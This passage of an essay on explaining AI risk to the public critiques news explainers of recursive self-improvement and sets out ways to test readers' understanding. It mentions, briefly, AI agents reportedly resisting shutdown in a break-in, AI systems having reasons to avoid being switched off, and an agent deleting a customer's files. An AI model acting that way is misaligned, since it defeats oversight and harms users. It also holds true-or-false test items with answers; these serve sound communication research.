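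Missing steps are harder to spot than wrong tenses, because they sit between sentences that are each accurate. A useful trick is to put "therefore" between each pair of sentences and see whether it holds. Take "AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Soon nobody will be able to control it." The "therefore" needs at least three more claims. Faster coding has to bring new models sooner, people have to lose time for testing as a result, and a fault that gets through has to be one they can't correct later. There may not be room for all of this, but one linking sentence already helps:

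> AI writes most of Anthropic's code, which helps the company build models faster. If new models arrive faster than people can test them, a serious fault could go undetected.

### Two explainers of recursive self-improvement

These faults appear in competent journalism, including two widely read explainers from September 2026. Both are mostly accurate, but the first sentence of each is its worst.

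Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, written for Axios, begins with a fear that is supposedly moving closer to reality, "AI learning to make itself unstoppable". "Learning to make itself" fails the mind pass because it suggests that some AI system has this aim, while the developments he goes on to describe are companies automating more of their research. "Unstoppable" fails the certainty pass because he says in the next sentence only that self-improvement "could" make systems harder to control, and then that the threshold "doesn't represent danger by itself". He also calls the threshold a "rubicon", which means a point of no return, although the handover from people to AI may be too gradual to have one. Nothing needs correcting in the proof pass.

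The last pass finds two problems. The opening is in the present tense, and the statement that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet" comes at the very end. Further down, Scribner mentions the theory that advanced AI might resist shutdown, and adds that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in showed signs of this. The investigators' August report gives little support for that, since some of those agents deliberately gave up their own runs. A better opening would be:

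> AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building new models. Some researchers fear that this work could speed up until people no longer have time to find one model's faults before the next arrives.

Scribner rightly includes a "reality check" with the critics' view that the milestone mostly reflects the automation of coding, but readers who stop after the first line will miss it.

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published in the Los Angeles Times, opens with the prospect of models "teaching themselves autonomously", which it says is coming ever closer to reality. On the mind pass, "teaching themselves" leaves out the people who choose the goals, run the training and judge the result. The article mentions human involvement a few paragraphs later, when it explains that Claude's share of Anthropic's research is under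 human supervision. It then quotes Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, on what has been happening for years, and his example is people using one generation of models to write code for the next. This is so different from the opening that a reader could reasonably be unsure which of the two is the news.

On certainty, the article says the models don't work completely autonomously, "at least not yet", which implies that they will. According to the headline, leading laboratories "say the scenario is near", but this is stronger than what they say in the text. Anthropic hasn't said how close the scenario is, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how to get all the way there safely. Only Elon Musk gives a date for full automation, the end of 2027 at the latest.

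The article also leaves out a step. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, says the work gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. That follows only if the remaining human work and the experiments don't hold everything up, which the article could have said in one added clause.

A fairer first sentence might read:

> AI companies say their models do a growing share of the research behind new models, under human supervision, and some expect the models will eventually need no supervision.

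Writers don't always choose their headlines, but they can at least make sure that their first sentence is accurate. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), for example, is the same Associated Press text under a headline that quotes Aguirre calling full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

A draft can avoid oversimplifying in very little space. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes a loop that runs without people, then says plainly that the "fully autonomous version does not exist, yet". Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* has an alarming title, but it says that nobody knows what the consequences would be and that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits at first.

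### "It is just autocomplete"

Reassuring sentences fail the same tests. "It is just autocomplete" contains a good deal of truth, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and is first trained to predict what comes next. People who say it are often reacting, with reason, to a claim that a chatbot has feelings.

The mind pass turns up no human verbs in this sentence, but the sentence has the opposite fault of making AI sound too limited. "Autocomplete" makes readers think of the phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank", so they won't expect an AI system to be able to break into a company's network. Shanahan's argument doesn't support the sentence either. He objects to saying that a model "knows" things, but he also distinguishes the bare model from the larger system that people build around it, which may do much more than continue a text.

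Saying that an AI system "just" predicts words fails the certainty pass because it claims that nothing else about the system matters. It can also lead readers to conclude that the system can't pursue a goal or do any harm. That conclusion doesn't follow from the simple mechanism, since a chess program only does arithmetic and still beats people at chess.

The last pass finds that the sentence is out of date as well as incomplete. It leaves out the later training on whole tasks and the software that carries out an agent's instructions. Someone who wants to calm an anxious reader can say all this and still be calming:

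> A language model writes one piece of text at a time and can do so without feelings. But its developers also train it to complete tasks, and when it runs as an agent, its text can have real effects.

Dismissals by experts need checking too. Bentley told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself was "nonsense", but he described the idea as AI "magically" starting to do so, a version hardly anyone defends. His reasons support a narrower claim about what AI can't yet do alone.

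Bentley's view also doesn't seem typical. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, in which 2.9 percent said that AI would never improve itself recursively and 26.2 percent said that it already does. The poll was small and its definition allowed for some human involvement, so it can't show that Bentley is wrong about AI improving itself without any. A writer who quotes him could write, "Bentley doubts that AI can improve itself without people, because it still depends on their expertise and equipment."

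## Testing whether people understood

Readers can get the wrong idea from a draft even when every sentence has passed review, and the only way to find out is to ask them what they understood. Most published tests of explanations of AI risk, including the Seismic test and the Engagious groups, check only whether people became more worried or more willing to act. A test of worry would count an article as a success if it convinced readers that chatbots hate people, because they would be more worried even though they understood less.

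In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked how it had changed their level of concern. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned. Concern was a sensible measure because Wilson wants to build a mass movement, but it can't show whether people learned anything true. One text said AI takes its goals literally, like a genie, which no longer fits today's models well, and some people may have become more concerned because they believed it. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and no comparison group read a different kind of text.

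### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, did make a before-and-after comparison when it polled about 570 Americans in 2024. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the polls "small and scrappy". Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or take away much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate.

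In the main round, which had 500 participants, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average rise was very small, about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had moved up or down at random, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in 15.

An earlier round of polling listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that one of the arguments applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. The polls didn't test which readers understood the issue better, so they don't show whether counterarguments help to inform people, though a campaigner might see the result as a reason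 to leave them out.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. A commenter on the post offered a possible reason. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, while the participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. Some participants may have lowered their estimates because they understood the experts' figure and took it seriously.

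The comparison text was an "argument" that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top for being compelling. The exact order means little, since each argument had only about 45 readers and all the average scores fell between 2 and 3. Still, people evidently gave decent ratings to a text unrelated to the danger.

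A control is a comparison text that doesn't make the argument being tested. Without one, researchers can't tell how much of a change comes from the argument and how much from reading anything about AI and then answering a researcher's questions. Suppose 79 percent of people said they were more concerned after reading about AI risk, but 60 percent said so after reading about music. The argument would then account for only 19 percentage points.

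A control group also helps when the form of the question affects the answers. AI Impacts found that more people changed their estimates, in both directions, when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start. If the treatment and control groups use the same slider, its effect should be about the same in each.

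### The Harvard event

The Harvard audience whose average estimate of catastrophe was 50.5 percent before the event had no comparison group. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes in March 2026 about the book he had written with Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after:

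| How much they said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who knew nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Two people account for the fall among the self-described experts, and each probably moved one step down the answer scale. Steps in the middle of that scale are 20 points wide, so the survey can't detect small changes of mind. It also asked people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, which may have pushed all the estimates up.

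Without a control group, the figures can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending an hour in a room with a persuasive speaker. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper, were also the two speakers. They acknowledge most of these limits, and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry. They also asked people only after the event how much they had known before it. Someone whose mind had just changed might well have decided that they had known very little.

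Newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and not just getting confused. But people can also become more confident in a mistake, and no question tested whether anyone could explain why AI might be hard to control. The event changed what newcomers said about the risk, at least for that evening, but it is unknown whether they understood it better.

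### Interview, draft, explain back, compare

A better procedure, the mental-models method, starts before the writer drafts anything. A mental model is a person's idea of how something works. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method about 30 years ago to explain risks such as radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) starts from the principle that an explanation should concentrate on what people need to know and don't know yet.

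The writer first lists what people need to know, with help from experts. For AI control, the five statements can serve as that list. The writer then interviews people from the intended audience to find out what they already believe. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives an example from the radon research. People assumed that radon, like toxic waste, contaminated a house for a very long time, when the problem was easy to fix. More warnings about radon's dangers would not have corrected this belief.

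The interview should open with a question that doesn't suggest an answer. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews from the early 1990s that began with little more than "tell us about climate change". People talked about spray cans and the ozone hole but rarely about energy use, so the researchers learned that people were confusing climate change with ozone depletion. A question about power stations would have suggested energy use to them.

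An interviewer could ask, "What do you think happens inside a chatbot when you ask it something?" and follow up with "Can you tell me more about that?" Questions about training or shutdown should come later. The interviewer has to resist correcting mistakes, which experts find especially hard. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to hear the most common beliefs. One-to-one interviews work better than focus groups because people in a group tend to keep quiet about beliefs the others don't share.

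A survey can then show how common each belief is. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, reanalyses a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. A third of respondents thought that programmers had written down rules for how an AI system should write. When asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45 percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, while 28 percent said it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better. People were choosing from a list, so some may have picked whatever sounded most likely. But if this many people believe in a database, many readers will assume that a company can fix a misbehaving AI system by correcting an entry, and an article about training should address that assumption.

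A few people from the audience read the draft aloud and say what they are thinking as they read. Afterwards they explain it in their own words without looking at it. Suppose a reader of the 100-word explanation given earlier says, "So once it's running, you can't turn it off." The sentence about shutdown says only that a system can have a reason to avoid it. The writer could add that this doesn't mean the system would succeed, and test the new version on someone else.

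A handful of readers can catch common misreadings. If 30 percent of the audience would misread a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of five readers does so is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

With ten readers it rises to about 97 percent. Five readers will usually miss a mistake that only one reader in 20 makes.

The last step is to assign each person in a larger group at random to either the finished text or another one, then compare the results. Researchers who use the method often skip this step. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches from 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 that also designed and tested a text or video. Researchers reported assigning people at random in only five of those. All 12 found some benefit, usually in knowledge. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and none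 of it concerns AI.

The review also points out that people who write both the explanation and the questions tend to ask about things that only their own text mentions. Someone else should therefore write the questions, based on the list of what people need to know.

### Six sample questions

Asking people whether they understood is not enough. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) found that people's ratings of their own knowledge did not match their test results. Self-ratings are still the usual method. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) mentions a group of 16 scales for measuring knowledge of AI, 13 of which rely on self-ratings.

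True-or-false statements are quick to score, and they give fewer hints than multiple-choice questions do. These six cover all five statements, and a reader can get them wrong by being too relaxed or too alarmed:

| Statement | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers write the rules a chatbot follows when it answers a question. | False | Too relaxed: the reader thinks developers can simply rewrite a bad rule |
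| An AI system that did well in every test could still behave badly in a new situation. | True | Too relaxed: the reader trusts tests completely |
| An AI system with no feelings could still have a reason to avoid being switched off. | True | Too relaxed: the reader thinks only a living thing could resist |
| Mathematicians have proved that nobody can control advanced AI. | False | Too alarmed: the reader has mistaken an open problem for an impossible one |
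| AI systems now design and train new AI systems with no people involved. | False | Too alarmed: the reader has mistaken a forecast for news |
| A leading AI company has paused some of its training for safety reasons. | True | Too alarmed: the reader thinks nobody can stop anything |

Someone who always picks the more alarming answer, always picks the more reassuring one, always answers "true" or always answers "false" gets three right. Guessing also gets three right on average. A score well above three therefore suggests that the person knows something, whatever their attitude to AI.

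A test with only the top three statements would reward alarm. Tests on other topics can have the same problem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes pairs of opposite mistakes, such as believing that models think like humans and believing that they understand nothing. If a test checked for only one mistake in a pair, a reader who moved from that mistake to the other would look better informed.

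The questions should have answers that people on both sides of the debate can accept. A statement such as "AI will probably escape human control" would test whether people agree rather than whether they understood. The correct answer to the statement about AI systems training new ones could change, so anyone who reuses the test should check that answer first.

Readers can also say how sure they are of each answer, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a wrong answer holds a false belief, while someone who is 55 percent sure may never have thought about the question. After the test, everyone should see the correct answers, because people sometimes remember a false statement from a test as true.

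Recognising a true statement is easier than applying it. A short scenario can test whether readers can apply what they read: "A company's AI agent passed all its safety checks, then deleted a customer's files. A manager says the checks must have been faked. What else could explain it?" A good answer would mention that the checks may not have covered this situation. Answers to scenarios take longer to mark, and two people should mark them separately without knowing which text each reader saw.

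### How many readers a test needs

The number depends mostly on how big an improvement the writer hopes to detect. Let p₁ be the share who answer a question correctly after the control text and p₂ the share after the new explanation. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, meaning that two equally good texts would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it would detect a real improvement of the expected size four times out of five. For a rise from 50 to 60 percent, the calculation is

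7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

The test therefore needs about 385 people per group, or 770 altogether. A rise from 50 to 70 percent needs only about 90 per group, because doubling the improvement cuts the number to roughly a quarter. Wilson had 25 readers for each text, so the test could reliably detect an improvement only if the share of correct answers rose from 50 to at least about 85 percent.

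Tests of this size are affordable. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people recruited online, or about $1.57 each, to read something for a few minutes. At that price, 770 people would cost around $1,200 and 180 people under $300. People recruited online may differ from the intended audience, though, so a test of an explanation meant for pensioners should include pensioners.

The writer should choose one main measure in advance, such as the total score or the question about the text's most important point. Testing all six questions separately gives six chances of a false positive. If the explanation taught nobody anything and the questions were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a 5 percent significance threshold would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent.

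The right control text depends on what the writer wants to know. Comparing the explanation with an unrelated text shows whether it teaches anything, while comparing it with an existing news article on the same subject shows whether it does better than what people would otherwise read. If the test may show no difference, it should also include a text expected to produce one, which is why Hou and colleagues added alarming articles to their experiment. If possible, the writer should ask the questions again some weeks later, since people can answer correctly right after reading and soon forget.

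### When understanding rises and worry falls

Researchers can also measure worry, as long as they report it separately from understanding. Suppose people who read the explanation understand more than the control group but worry less. If the aim was to inform, the explanation worked, since readers who give up an exaggerated belief have good reason to worry less.

The total score can hide a problem, though. Suppose 70 percent of the explanation's readers reject the claim about a mathematical proof, compared with 40 percent of the control group. But only 45 percent of readers know that a system can pass its tests and still misbehave elsewhere, compared with 60 percent of the control group. The readers' total is higher because the 30-point gain outweighs the 15-point loss, but the explanation has also given some people false reassurance. The writer should restore whatever made the limits of testing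 clear.

Understanding AI better need not always shift worry in the same direction. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys mainly from North America and Europe and reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about certain risks. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found that people with high knowledge scores acknowledged the risks more readily and wanted stricter rules, while people who called themselves advanced or expert had views closer to those of low scorers. These findings all compare different people, so they can't show how learning more would change any one person's views.

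If readers become less worried, an organisation that hoped to raise concern may be tempted to call that a failure and go back to an earlier, more frightening draft. It can guard against this by writing down, before anyone reads the text, which result would count as success.
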